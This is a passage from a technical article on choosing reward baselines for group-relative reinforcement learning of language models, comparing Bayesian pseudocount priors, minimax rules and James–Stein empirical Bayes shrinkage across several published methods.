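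| One pseudo-failure | 1.9 | 9.0 | 21.9 | 27.8 | p below 0.68 |

At p = 0.02, the rule of succession has an error of 0.0108, more than four times the group mean's 0.0025. Most of this error is bias, since the baseline averages 0.116, almost six times the true success rate. The group mean is accurate here because rewards vary little on a prompt that almost always fails, which leaves little noise for a prior to remove.

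In *NGRPO*, Nan and colleagues add a single pseudo-success, which increases the error in the estimated success rate for every prompt whose true success rate is below 0.32. A single pseudo-failure would reduce the error on those prompts, but every response in a group of eight failures would still have zero advantage, so the group would provide no training signal.

For a given m and p, setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best pseudocount:

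κ* = p(1 − p)/(m − p)²

With m = 0.5, the best pseudocount κ* is 5.25 at p = 0.3 but only 0.085 at p = 0.02. When κ* is small compared with G, adding pseudo-observations reduces the error up to a pseudocount of about 2κ* and increases it beyond that limit. At p = 0.1, κ* is 0.56 and the limit is 1.2, so Jeffreys' prior slightly reduces the error and the rule of succession increases it.

### The minimax choice

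A cautious designer who knows nothing about the prompts might choose a minimax estimator, which has the smallest possible worst-case error. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, derived such estimators for several problems with squared error. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, derives the minimax estimator for a success rate p by finding a pseudocount and prior mean that make the error the same for every p.

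Multiplying out the top of the error formula gives

(κ² − G)p² + (G − 2κ²m)p + κ²m²

The p² term vanishes if κ = √G, and the p term then vanishes if m = ½. The error is then 1/(4(1 + √G)²) for every p. At G = 8 this is 0.017, compared with 0.031 for the group mean at its worst point, p = 0.5.

The proof that no other estimator has a lower maximum error needs both the constant error and the fact that this baseline is the posterior mean under a Beta(√G/2, √G/2) prior. Because it is the posterior mean, no estimator has a smaller average error under that prior. An estimator whose error was below 0.017 everywhere would have a smaller average, so no such estimator exists.

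Hoff shows that the same rule is also minimax for partial-credit rewards between 0 and 1. For a given mean, 0/1 rewards have the highest variance of any rewards in this range, so they remain the worst case.

The minimax rule reduces error near p = 0.5 but increases it substantially near 0 and 1. At p = 0.02 and G = 8, its error is seven times that of the group mean. The range of p in which it helps also narrows as groups grow, from 0.13–0.87 at G = 4 to 0.2–0.8 at G = 16. At G = 4, the minimax rule is the same as the rule of succession because √G = 2.

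The result also depends on the error measure. Hoff notes that the plain group mean becomes minimax if the squared error is divided by p(1 − p), which gives more weight to errors on very hard and very easy prompts. The minimax rule for unweighted squared error also has a prior that changes with the group size, so it cannot express a belief about prompts, whose success rates do not depend on the number of rollouts.

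### Comparison with measured success rates

Koyluoglu's *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* fits a Beta distribution to Qwen3-4B's solve rates, which can be used to test the fixed priors. Koyluoglu sampled the model eight times on each prompt in the DeepScaleR mathematics collection, counted the prompts with each number of successes from 0 to 8, and fitted the distribution to those nine counts. The fitted parameters are 0.323 and 0.305, which sum to about 0.63 pseudo-observations. Both are well below 1, so the distribution is U-shaped, with about 21% of prompts having success rates below 0.05 and 23% above 0.95.

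On such prompts, the rule of succession puts too much weight on its prior. At G = 4, the fitted distribution implies a shrinkage weight of 0.14, but the rule uses 0.33. At G = 8, only about 39% of prompts fall in the range where the rule improves on the group mean. Averaging the error formula over the fitted distribution gives the following changes in error relative to the group mean.

| Prior | Change in average squared error, G = 4 | G = 8 |
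|---|---|---|
| Fitted, Beta(0.323, 0.305) | −14% | −7% |
| Jeffreys | −10% | −5% |
| Rule of succession | +15% | +15% |
| Minimax | +15% | +42% |
| One pseudo-success | +29% | +19% |

For these prompts, the rule of succession gives a worse baseline than no prior, even on average. Jeffreys' prior gets most of the available benefit, but even the fitted prior removes only 7% of the error in a group of eight, because the success rates vary so much that their average is a poor estimate of any one prompt's rate.

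These figures describe one model on one dataset, before training. The fitted curve is within 12% of the observed count in each of the nine bins. Koyluoglu also compared its predictions with the share of unanimous groups during training of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and found them 3 to 5 percentage points too high. A different set of prompts could easily call for more shrinkage. For example, a pseudocount of 2 is right for success rates that average one half with a standard deviation of 0.29, whereas the fitted distribution has a standard deviation of 0.39.

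The appropriate prior also depends on which prompts are used in training. Koyluoglu's curriculum favours prompts whose rewards vary. In a 500-step run, 89% of the prompts it selected had three, four or five initial successes in eight, though such prompts made up only 18% of the collection. Their success rates are much closer to one half, so a prior fitted to the whole collection would shrink their estimates too little.

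### A prompt's own past results

If the model's earlier results on a prompt are available, they can be added to the fitted prior. If Qwen3-4B had solved a prompt in four of eight earlier attempts, the new prior would be Beta(4.32, 4.30), with a mean of 0.50 and a pseudocount of 8.6. If it had failed all eight, the prior would be Beta(0.32, 8.30), with a mean of 0.04 and the same pseudocount. Eight more failures would then give a baseline of 0.02, compared with 0.1 under the rule of succession.

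This treats old rollouts as if the current model had produced them, which is true only if p has not changed. Suppose p was 0.2 when the model last saw a prompt and is now 0.5. The old group's mean differs from the current p for two reasons, the change itself and the noise in eight rollouts, so its expected squared distance from p is

0.3² + 0.2 × 0.8/8 = 0.11

Replacing (m − p)² with 0.11 in the error formula gives an error of 0.035 when the old results count in full (κ = 8), which is worse than the 0.031 from ignoring them. Counting them as only two pseudo-observations lowers the error to 0.024. The best pseudocount is 0.25/0.11, or about 2.3. If p had been 0.5 all along, the best pseudocount would have been eight, and the error would have been half that of ignoring the old results.

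A common way to discount old results is to multiply all stored successes and failures by a factor λ below 1 before adding each new group. A group from five visits ago counts for λ⁵ of its original size. After many visits, the stored counts settle at λG/(1 − λ) pseudo-observations, and the shrinkage weight equals λ. With groups of eight, the history counts as eight pseudo-observations at λ = 0.5 and 72 at λ = 0.9. The higher value makes the baseline very smooth but slow to reflect improvement.

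Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PSPO*, use an equivalent rule. They keep a running average V of each prompt's rewards and update it with each new group:

new V = old V + α · (group mean − old V)

The new V is the baseline, so the old V is the prior mean, with weight 1 − α. The experiments set α to 0.99. As the rule is written, this gives the newest group 99% of the weight and the old V 1%, which is equivalent to about 0.08 pseudo-observations for a group of eight. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about priors from a prompt's history. In the GRPO-based runs, the smoothing raised the average benchmark score for two of five models and lowered it for three.

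A larger obstacle is that many prompts have no recent history. In Koyluoglu's 250-step runs, each prompt came up only 0.03 to 0.21 times on average, so most were never used. He therefore tracks the nine bins instead of individual prompts, and every visit to a prompt updates the estimate for its whole bin. He estimates the standard deviation of rewards within a group, because the curriculum uses it to select prompts, but the problem of old data is the same.

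Koyluoglu uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes while one measures it. The filter stores an estimate and a variance for each bin, and it increases the variance slightly at every training step so that old evidence gradually loses weight. The estimate lags behind the model if this increase is too small and follows the noise in each new group if it is too large.

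For a quantity that drifts by d per update, he estimates the lag at about d/g and the noise variance at gR/2, where g is the weight on a new observation and R is the variance of one observation. He measured a drift of only 0.00006 to 0.0002 per update. With his chosen setting, each new group gets a weight of about 1.7% once the filter has settled. An average this slow suits a bin whose prompts appear constantly, but it would not suit a single prompt that comes up again only after hundreds of updates, because its success rate may have changed a lot by then.

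### A value model's prediction

A value model can supply a prior for a prompt that the policy has never attempted. On prompts like those in the DeepScaleR fit, within-prompt variance averages 0.096, so by the error formula a prediction with a typical error of 0.2 counts as 0.096/0.2², or 2.4, pseudo-observations. The collection's average success rate, used as the prior mean instead, counts as 0.63.

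*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes its predictions from a separate value model, which is trained beforehand and then frozen. The model predicts the probability of success on a new prompt from that prompt and 256 recent prompts with the rewards the policy earned on them. These 256 examples come from a buffer of the policy's latest 512 results. As the policy improves, the examples change and the predictions can rise, although the value model's parameters stay fixed. Preparing the value model took about 40 hours on 128 GPUs, using data from training runs of many other language models.

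The value model can still be wrong about an unfamiliar prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues split the error of the combined baseline into the noise in the group mean and the error in the prediction. With w as the prior's share, and Δ as the distance between the prediction and p, the mean squared error is

(1 − w)² · (noise variance) + w²Δ²

This is the error formula above in another form, and the best w again corresponds to a pseudocount of p(1 − p)/Δ². Neither p nor Δ is known, so they estimate both terms from the current rollouts. For the noise variance they use its largest possible value, which is 1/(4G) on a 0/1 scale (their own rewards are −1 and 1). For Δ² they take the squared gap between the group mean and the prediction, subtract the noise bound, and replace any negative result with zero. The prior's share then simplifies to

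w = 1/(4G · gap²), or 1 if that is smaller

In a group of eight, a gap of up to 0.18 between the prediction and the group's mean reward counts as noise, and the baseline equals the prediction. For larger gaps, the prior's weight falls quickly. If all eight rollouts fail, predictions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 give baselines of 0.10, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03. Eight failures contradict a confident prediction of success more strongly than a modest one, so the confident prediction raises the baseline less.

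The value model's prediction is fixed before the group's rewards are observed, but the weight on it depends on those rewards, so the baseline is not a posterior mean under a fixed prior. Such a mean would rise with each additional success, or stay constant if the prior put all its probability on one value. With a prediction of 0.5, however, the baseline is 0.06 if the group has no successes and 0.5 if it has three, four or five.

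Using the largest possible noise makes the rule rely too heavily on the prediction for hard prompts. Suppose a prompt has a true success rate of 0.02 and a predicted rate of 0.2. With a group of four, the rule keeps the prediction as the baseline whenever it is within 0.25 of the group mean. The baseline therefore stays at 0.2 when the group has zero or one success, as more than 99% of groups do. Its squared error is then about 0.032, compared with 0.005 for the group mean. Four failures are weak evidence against a rate of 0.2, so no rule could correct the prediction with confidence, but a fixed pseudocount of 2 with the same prediction would have reduced the error to 0.006.

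The full method samples more rollouts when the group's results disagree with the prediction. It starts with four per prompt and adds two at a time, up to sixteen. If the prediction is 0.5 and every attempt fails, it samples all sixteen. If the prediction is 0.2, four failures are within the tolerance and sampling stops, so the hard prompt above gets no extra rollouts.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested the combined baseline with fixed group sizes, adjusting the number of prompts to keep the total number of rollouts constant. With four or eight rollouts per prompt, it outperformed ordinary GRPO with sixteen on mathematics benchmarks. With one or two, training failed to converge. They attribute this to the few values that the average reward of such a small group can take. With two rollouts, the average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so by chance it is often far enough from a good prediction that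 the rule discounts the prediction.

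## Estimating the prior from other prompts

Estimating a prior from the rest of the batch takes less compute than training a value model. One training step covers dozens or hundreds of prompts, and their rewards can supply both a prior mean and a pseudocount. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from related cases instead of fixing it in advance. Researchers who apply it to group-relative training usually justify it with the James–Stein theorem, which concerns normally distributed measurements.

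### The James–Stein theorem

Suppose we measure k unrelated quantities once each. The measurement X_i equals the true value θ_i plus a normal error with variance 1, and the errors are independent. If we use each measurement as the estimate of its own quantity, the total squared error averages k. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that for three or more quantities another estimator has a lower total error, whatever the true values are. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula in 1961. Choose a guess μ_i for each quantity before seeing the data, and then use

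estimate of θ_i = μ_i + (1 − (k − 2)/S) · (X_i − μ_i), where S = Σ (X_i − μ_i)²

The expected total error is 2 if all the guesses are right. It rises towards k as the guesses get worse but never reaches it.

The theorem requires normal measurement errors with equal variance, a loss equal to the sum of the squared estimation errors, and at least three quantities. With one or two quantities, no estimator has lower expected loss than the raw measurements for all true values. The common variance need not be known, since James and Stein also proved a version that uses a separate estimate of it.

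Without good guesses, one can pull the measurements towards their average. Estimating the centre from the data uses one more degree of freedom, so k − 3 replaces k − 2 and the theorem applies only to four or more quantities. With 64 quantities, the expected total error is 64 without shrinkage. Shrinkage reduces it to 3 if all the true values are equal, and to at most 34 if their variance equals the noise variance.

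The improvement is possible because noise makes the measurements more spread out than the true values, by an amount that depends only on the noise variance and k. We can therefore use the spread of many measurements to estimate how much of their distance from the average is noise, which we couldn't do from a single measurement.

### The empirical Bayes reading

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, derive the same formula from a prior. Let the true values come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The posterior mean then pulls each measurement towards μ with weight

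w = 1/(1 + τ²)

This is the normal-model shrinkage weight from earlier, with group means measured in units of their own standard error. We don't know τ², but each measurement has total variance 1 + τ² around μ, so we can estimate τ² from S. The expected value of (k − 2)/S is exactly 1/(1 + τ²), and replacing w with (k − 2)/S gives the James–Stein formula.

Estimating the weight loses little accuracy when there are many quantities. James–Stein achieves (k − 2)/k of the error reduction that the true prior would give, or (k − 3)/k if it also estimates the centre. For 64 prompts, the second fraction is 95%. The estimated weight also protects against a badly chosen prior, because widely scattered values make S large and w small. If (k − 2)/S exceeds 1, the formula moves estimates past the centre, so Efron and Morris recommend capping the weight at 1.

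Their best-known example involves 0/1 outcomes. They used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The formula put 79% of the weight on the group's average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 on the scale they used, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players.

### Why 0/1 rewards fall outside the theorem

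A batting average, like a group's mean reward, is a proportion of successes, and the noise in a proportion depends on the true rate. To keep the variance close to 1, Efron and Morris transformed each average y into √n · arcsin(2y − 1), where n is the number of attempts. At n = 45, they found that the standard deviation was within 0.036 of 1 for every success rate between 0.15 and 0.85.

The transformation fails for small groups and hard prompts. With eight rollouts, the transformed variance is 0.57 at p = 0.02 and 0.03 at p = 0.001. The result is also not close to normal, since 85% of groups at p = 0.02 have a mean of zero.

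James and Stein also state a result for non-normal errors, which permits shrinkage in proportion to the smallest noise variance among the quantities being estimated. A prompt that the model always or never solves has zero noise variance, so the result permits no shrinkage in a batch that contains one.

With 0/1 rewards, no method that shrinks group means towards a batch average can guarantee a total error no larger than that of the group means themselves. Alam (1979), in *Estimation of Multinomial Probabilities*, notes that the observed proportion is admissible for a single success rate under squared error, meaning that no estimator is at least as accurate for every success rate p and more accurate for some. Now consider a batch in which every prompt except one has a success rate of exactly 0 or 1. The group means are exact for those prompts, so all of their error comes from the remaining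 one. To never do worse in total, another method would have to be at least as accurate as the group mean on that prompt for every p. Admissibility then implies that it could not be more accurate for any p, so it could not make up for any error on the other prompts. Shrinking the exact means towards a batch average adds such error, so the method has a larger total error than the group means for at least one value of p.

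A weaker claim survives. Let v be the average noise variance of a group mean, which is the average of p(1 − p) divided by G, and let s be the variance of p across prompts. A baseline that gives weight w to the true average success rate has an average squared error of

(1 − w)² · v + w² · s

As with a Beta prior, the best weight, w = v/(v + s), reduces the error by a fraction w. This result holds for any distributions with finite variances, not just normal ones, but only on average over prompts, and it assumes that v and s are known.

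### Leave-one-out shrinkage within a batch

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the classical guarantee does not cover their rewards and start from the average error instead. For one rollout of one prompt, in a batch of n prompts, their method takes five steps:

1. Average the other G − 1 rewards in the rollout's group.
2. Average the group means of the other n − 1 prompts.
3. Estimate v by dividing the sample variance of each other group's rewards by G and averaging the results.
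4. Estimate s by the variance of the other prompts' group means.
5. Set w to (n − 1)/n times v/(v + s), and combine the averages from steps 1 and 2 with weights 1 − w and w.

No step uses the reward of the rollout under evaluation, which keeps the policy gradient unbiased.

Suppose the other prompts have an average reward of 0.5 and w is 0.2. In a group of four responses with one success, the other three responses to the success are all failures, so its baseline is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and its advantage is +0.9. Each failure has one success and two failures as its other responses, so its baseline is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.37 and its advantage is −0.37. Without shrinkage, the advantages would be +1 for the success and −0.33 for each failure.

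The published estimator and its code divide the within-prompt variance by G, but the theorem behind the formula divides it by G − 1, because step 1 averages G − 1 rewards. With four rollouts, dividing by G understates the noise variance by a quarter.

In the batch with a single uncertain prompt, the method can do worse than no shrinkage. For the uncertain prompt, all the other groups are unanimous, so step 3 estimates zero noise and the method does not shrink the baseline. For every other prompt, a mixed result from the uncertain one makes the estimated noise positive, and the method moves an exact baseline away from the true value. The added error is tiny in a batch of 64.

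Zeng and colleagues found that the weight fell during training as they sampled more rollouts and as the policy became more deterministic. It was also lower when they mixed very easy and very hard logic puzzles, because success rates then varied more between prompts.

### A random-effects version for image generation

Yu, Kothawade and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage*, apply the idea to image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over several steps. A schedule sets the noise level at each step. They leave the generator unchanged and train a small network to choose the schedule for each pair of text prompt and starting noise. In the main experiments, the network samples two schedules per pair, and a model of human preferences scores the resulting images. The leave-one-out mean for each sample is therefore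 the other sample's reward, which makes the baseline as noisy as it can be.

They use the normal model introduced earlier for graded rewards, which they call a random-effects model. It suits continuous preference scores better than 0/1 rewards. The baseline combines the leave-one-out mean for the case with the average of all other rewards in the batch. As in the previous method, the weight compares the noise in the leave-one-out mean with the variance between cases:

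w = [σ²/(G − 1)] / [σ²/(G − 1) + τ²]

Here σ² is the variance of rewards within a prompt, and τ² is the variance of true mean rewards across prompts. The method estimates τ² by subtracting σ²/G, the variance due to sampling noise, from the variance of the observed prompt means, and sets the estimate to zero if the result is negative.

Yu and colleagues state that this baseline always has a lower expected squared error than the leave-one-out mean when the batch contains at least three cases. Their proof uses the true variances, but the method has to estimate them. The threshold of three comes from the James–Stein theorem with a centre fixed in advance, but their centre is a batch average, for which the classical theorem requires at least four cases. This difference does not matter in practice for their batches of 16 or 32.

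### Running statistics in EBPO

*EBPO*, from researchers at Meta, estimates its prior from the whole training history instead of one batch. It uses Welford's algorithm, which updates a mean and a variance one value at a time without storing past data. One set of statistics takes in every reward and another takes in every group mean. From these it calculates

w = (σ²/G) / (σ²/G + τ²)

where σ² is the variance of individual rewards and τ² the variance of group means. The running average reward gets weight w in the baseline. EBPO then standardises the resulting advantages across the batch.

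Because the history contains thousands of groups, the estimates vary much less from step to step than those from a batch of 64. But the algorithm weights the first training step as heavily as the latest, so the prior lags behind an improving policy. If the average success rate climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.6, the running average is only 0.4 at the end.

At any given step, the prior mean and the weight are the same for all prompts, so two groups of eight failures in the same batch get the same penalty, even if one prompt is easy and the other nearly impossible. *EBPO* describes its penalty as stronger for failures on easy tasks than on hard ones, but this is true only when the running average changes, for example between an easy and a hard phase of training.

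### How much each method shrinks

The methods differ most in how they estimate the variance of success rates between prompts. Observed group means vary because the prompts have different success rates, which contributes s, and because each mean comes from a few rollouts, which contributes v. The variance of group means is therefore s + v on average, but only s belongs in the formula for the weight.

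Zeng and colleagues use the whole spread of the group averages, including sampling noise. Their weight on the batch average is then about v/(2v + s), which cannot exceed one half. If every prompt had the same success rate, the best rule would rely almost entirely on the batch average, but theirs would still give half the weight to each group's own noisy average. On two sets of logic puzzles they report weights of 0.43 and 0.41, close to that ceiling. With four rollouts per prompt, a weight of 0.43 implies that the best weight is about 0.8 by the error formula. They measured the lowest gradient variance near 0.4, perhaps because the formula leaves out the lengths of the score vectors.

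*EBPO* also keeps the sampling noise in τ², because subtracting it could produce a negative variance, while the uncorrected value keeps the weight between 0 and 1 and favours the group mean. A negative estimate is a real concern for a single small batch, but less so for running statistics over thousands of groups, where it would rarely occur unless the prompts were almost equally difficult.

If σ² is the variance within prompts, as the paper's text defines it, EBPO's weight also stays below one half and below the best value. The published algorithm instead computes σ² from all rewards pooled together, which adds the differences between prompts to the noise. The weight still cannot exceed one half on average, but it is too high whenever the between-prompt variance exceeds the within-prompt variance divided by √G, or equivalently when κ is less than √G.

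Yu and colleagues are right in principle to subtract the noise, but their printed formula subtracts too much. It estimates σ² from the distance between each reward and its leave-one-out mean. That distance is G/(G − 1) times the distance from the group mean, so the estimate is too large by the square of this factor, which is 4 with two rollouts and 1.31 with eight. Suppose there are two rollouts per prompt and the variances within and between prompts are both 1. The best weight on the batch average is then 0.5. The formula instead estimates σ² as 4, subtracts 2 from a spread of 1.5, replaces the negative result with zero, and gives all the weight to the batch average.

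The table shows the weights these formulas would give in a very large batch with eight rollouts per prompt. One column uses the distribution Koyluoglu fitted to Qwen3-4B's success rates, for which κ is 0.63. The other uses an invented collection in which 95% of prompts have a success rate of 0.7 and the other 5% have a rate of 0.02.

| Method | Between-prompt variance | Weight, fitted distribution | Weight, 95/5 collection |
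|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight with the group mean | True value | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Best weight with the leave-one-out mean | True value | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Noise left in | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Yu and colleagues, as printed | Too much noise subtracted | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| *EBPO*, σ² within prompts | Noise left in | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| *EBPO*, σ² from pooled rewards | Noise left in | 0.16 | 0.37 |

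Success rates in the fitted distribution vary so much that every method except the pooled version of EBPO gives a weight near the best one. The choice of formula matters more when most prompts have similar success rates, which is also when shrinkage helps most. The standard fix would be to measure σ² around each group's own mean, with G − 1 in the denominator, and then subtract σ²/G from the spread. In a large batch, this would recover the best weight in both columns.

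### A lower total can hide a worse estimate

Even the best weight protects only the total. In the invented collection, suppose the common prompts are ordinary tasks that the model solves 70% of the time. On the rare prompts, such as the request for a flight to Portland, only a clarifying question earns a reward, and the model asks one in 2% of its rollouts. The best linear rule follows from four quantities:

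- The average success rate is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.666.
- The within-prompt variance is 0.95 × 0.21 + 0.05 × 0.0196 = 0.2005.
- The between-prompt variance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.68² = 0.0220.
- The pseudocount κ is 0.2005/0.0220, or about 9.1, so w is 9.1/17.1, or about 0.53.

Without shrinkage, the average squared error is 0.2005/8 = 0.0251. Shrinkage multiplies it by 1 − w, which gives 0.0117, a reduction of 53%.

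On a rare prompt, the group mean has an error of 0.0196/8 = 0.00245. The prior mean is 0.646 too high there, so after shrinkage the error is

0.467² × 0.00245 + 0.533² × 0.646² = 0.0005 + 0.1185 = 0.119

This is about 49 times the original error. The baseline on these rare prompts now averages 0.36, although their success rate is 0.02. On the common prompts, the error falls by 77%, from 0.0263 to 0.0061. Because 95% of prompts are common, the total error still falls, but the rare prompts' share of it rises from 0.5% to about half.

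The increase is so large partly because the group mean was already very accurate on the rare prompts. Zeng and colleagues' formula gives a lower weight of 0.35, which increases the error less, but the error on a rare prompt is still about 18 times that of the plain leave-one-out mean.

The James–Stein theorem has the same limitation even when its assumptions hold. Efron and Morris note that when k quantities are estimated together, the error for one of them can be as much as k/4 times the error of its raw measurement, or 16 times for 64 quantities. In the baseball data, the formula lowered Roberto Clemente's average from .400 to .290. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the estimate was slightly less accurate than his original average. Efron and Morris had chosen him as an unusually good hitter, but the formula shrank his average as if he were a typical player who had been lucky.

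Morris (2012) describes how shrinkage can lower the expected error of every component if we average over the distribution from which the true values come. In the 95/5 collection, shrinkage lowers the expected error from 0.0251 to 0.0117 for any prompt picked without knowing its type. But a particular prompt has one success rate at a given training step. The flight request's rate is 0.02 every time it comes up, so averaging over the other prompts that could have been picked does not make its baseline more accurate.

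### Limits on how far an estimate can move

One remedy is to cap how far shrinkage can move an estimate. The Bayes estimate has a high error for values far from the prior mean, so in 1971 Efron and Morris proposed compromises between it and the raw measurement, called limited translation rules. These rules apply the usual shrinkage formula to ordinary measurements and move extreme ones only a fixed distance.

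In the baseball example, one version of the rule allowed a change of at most 0.68 standard deviations. According to Efron and Morris, this cut the largest possible error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average and kept 80% of the expected reduction in error. Clemente's estimate became .351, much closer to his later average of .346. But the cap can also limit a helpful correction. Thurman Munson started at .178 and went on to hit .316. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, while the capped rule raised it only to .218. On these data, full shrinkage reduced the total error of the raw averages by a factor of 3.5, and the capped rule reduced it by a factor of 3.0.

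On the 95/5 collection, a group mean of eight rollouts has an average noise standard deviation of 0.158, so the same cap of 0.68 standard deviations lets the baseline move at most 0.108 from the group mean. After eight failures, the baseline is 0.108 instead of 0.355. The error on rare prompts drops from 0.119 to 0.014, which is about six times the group mean's error instead of 49 times. The error on common prompts rises from 0.0061 to 0.0090 because the cap also limits corrections to unlucky groups. Total error is 0.0093, lower than with full shrinkage, because the linear rule suited this two-part collection badly. In a collection without such outliers, a cap would usually raise the total error.

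### Separate priors for clusters of prompts

Another remedy is to shrink each prompt's estimate only towards those of similar prompts. Stein suggested in 1956 dividing the quantities into groups and shrinking each group separately. If a group contained only the rare prompts, their prior mean would be 0.02 and shrinkage would improve their estimates.

*EBPO* tries two ways of clustering mathematics problems. One uses GPT-4.1 to assign each problem to one of nine topics and presents the topics in sequence. The other orders problems from easy to hard by the starting model's success rate over sixteen attempts. To justify clustering, the paper splits the variance of success rates into variance within clusters and variance between cluster averages. A prior mean that matches the current cluster's average removes the between-cluster variance from its error.

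The argument assumes that the running average adapts quickly to each new topic cluster, but an average computed with Welford's algorithm doesn't, because it weights all past data equally. If nine equally large topics came one after another, the ninth would make up only a ninth of the average by the time it ended. Keeping separate statistics for each topic would solve this with almost no extra computation, whatever the training order. Even so, training in topic order beat training on shuffled data in seven of the paper's ten benchmark comparisons.

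Clusters help only if they separate prompts by success rate. If 5% of the prompts in every topic were rare, nine topic priors would increase the error on those prompts as much as a single shared prior. Imperfect separation can still help a great deal. In a cluster where half the prompts are rare and half are common, the wide spread of success rates lowers κ to about 1 and w to 0.11, so the error on a rare prompt rises by 37% instead of 49-fold.

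Finding good clusters takes information that the current batch does not contain. Ranking 17,000 problems by difficulty, with sixteen attempts at each, takes more than 270,000 responses, and the ranking goes out of date as the model learns. Small clusters also give noisier priors. By the James–Stein formula with an estimated centre, a batch of 64 achieves 95% of the available gain, but a cluster of seven achieves only 57%.

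### Heavier-tailed priors

A linear rule pulls each estimate toward the centre in proportion to how far away it is, so estimates for the most unusual prompts move furthest. This follows from the normal prior, under which extreme values are so improbable that noise is the likelier explanation. A prior with heavier tails makes a few extreme prompts plausible, so it pulls ordinary estimates strongly but moves an extreme one little when the evidence for it is clear.

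Efron (2019) explains that the normal prior is the simplest case of empirical Bayes and corresponds to the James–Stein estimator. One can also estimate the prior's shape from the data, either by fitting a flexible family of distributions or without assuming a family.

Under the true prior for the 95/5 collection, a prompt's success rate is either 0.7 or 0.02. An estimator using this prior and Bayes' rule would set the baseline to 0.02 after eight failures, 0.12 after one success in eight attempts, and 0.67 after two. A common prompt would almost never fail all eight times, so a prompt that does is almost certainly rare. A prompt with two successes is much more likely to be an unlucky common prompt than a rare one. No pseudocount can produce such uneven steps. The next table compares this estimator with the others.

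| Squared error × 1,000, G = 8 | Common prompts | Rare prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 26.3 | 2.5 | 25.1 |
| Best linear shrinkage | 6.1 | 119.1 | 11.7 |
| Linear shrinkage with a cap | 9.0 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Posterior mean under the true prior | 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.7 |

An estimator given the shape of the prior removes 97% of the total error. But it more than doubles the error on rare prompts, because about 1% of their groups contain two or more successes and look like groups from common prompts.

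In practice the shape of the prior has to come from data, and small groups provide little information about it. With eight rollouts, the number of successes can take only nine values, and their frequencies determine only the first eight moments of the prior, which very different priors can share. A batch of 64 prompts would contain about three of the rare ones on average, far too few to locate a second peak at 0.02. An estimator would have to pool many batches while the policy and its success rates keep changing. It would also need numerical fitting during training, which *EBPO* avoids by using a normal approximation with a closed formula.

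## Checking the expected policy gradient for bias

A baseline can estimate the success rate poorly and still produce the right policy gradient on average. The squared errors in the last two sections affect the noise in an update, but they do not show whether the average update points in the right direction.

### Three quantities called bias

Papers on group-relative training use the word "bias" for three different errors. The first is the average gap between the baseline and the success rate p. The second is the error in the advantage among only the groups that training keeps, since a unanimous group usually contributes nothing. The third is the error in the expected gradient, which is the difference between the average update and ∇J.

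For a prompt with a success rate of 0.02 and groups of eight, the table shows the average baseline over all groups and over mixed groups only, and the expected gradient as a multiple of the true gradient.

| Baseline, G = 8, p = 0.02 | Average, all groups | Average, mixed groups | Expected gradient ÷ true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.020 | 0.134 | 0.875 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.020 | 0.134 | 1 |
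| Group mean with one pseudo-success | 0.129 | 0.230 | 0.889 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

The expected gradient is exactly unbiased with the constant, even though the constant is by far the worst baseline. It is an eighth too small with the group mean, which is exactly right on average as a baseline.

### A fixed prior only rescales the gradient

The proof needs only two facts from the first section: the score averages zero over the policy's own samples, and reward times score averages ∇J. Now write the padded advantage of rollout i as an average of comparisons:

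r_i − b = [ Σ (r_i − r_j) + κ(r_i − m) ] / (G + κ)

The sum over all G rollouts in the group compares rollout i with itself, which always gives zero, and with the G − 1 other rollouts. The last term compares rollout i with the κ pseudo-observations.

Multiply each comparison by rollout i's score and take the average. For another rollout j, the r_i part gives ∇J and the r_j part gives zero, because r_j is independent of rollout i. For a pseudo-observation, the r_i part again gives ∇J and the fixed number m gives zero. So G − 1 + κ of the G + κ comparisons each contribute ∇J, and the self-comparison contributes nothing:

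E[(r_i − b) · ∇ log π(y_i | x)] = (1 − 1/(G + κ)) · ∇J

The proof does not assume that rewards are 0 or 1, so it also covers partial credit. The factor by which the expected gradient shrinks does not depend on the prior mean m. At G = 8, the factor is 8/9 with either one pseudo-success or one pseudo-failure, and 9/10 with the rule of succession, which adds one of each. If κ is the same for every prompt, the whole expected gradient shrinks by the same factor, and a slightly larger learning rate cancels the shrinkage.

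Leaving each rollout's own reward out of the baseline removes the factor. The padded leave-one-out baseline is (sum of the other rewards + κm)/(G − 1 + κ), and the advantage from the full padded baseline is exactly 1 − 1/(G + κ) times the leave-one-out advantage. Without padding, this factor is (G − 1)/G, as in the first section. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the unpadded leave-one-out gradient as an average over all pairs of rollouts, where each pair contributes half the product of its reward difference and its score difference. Padding adds comparisons with imaginary rollouts that have no score.

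Zeng and colleagues warn that a shrinkage baseline biases the gradient if it includes the rollout's own reward. With a fixed weight, this bias only multiplies the expected gradient by a factor common to all prompts. Excluding the rollout's own reward matters more when the weight varies across prompts or depends on the rewards, because the factor then varies too.

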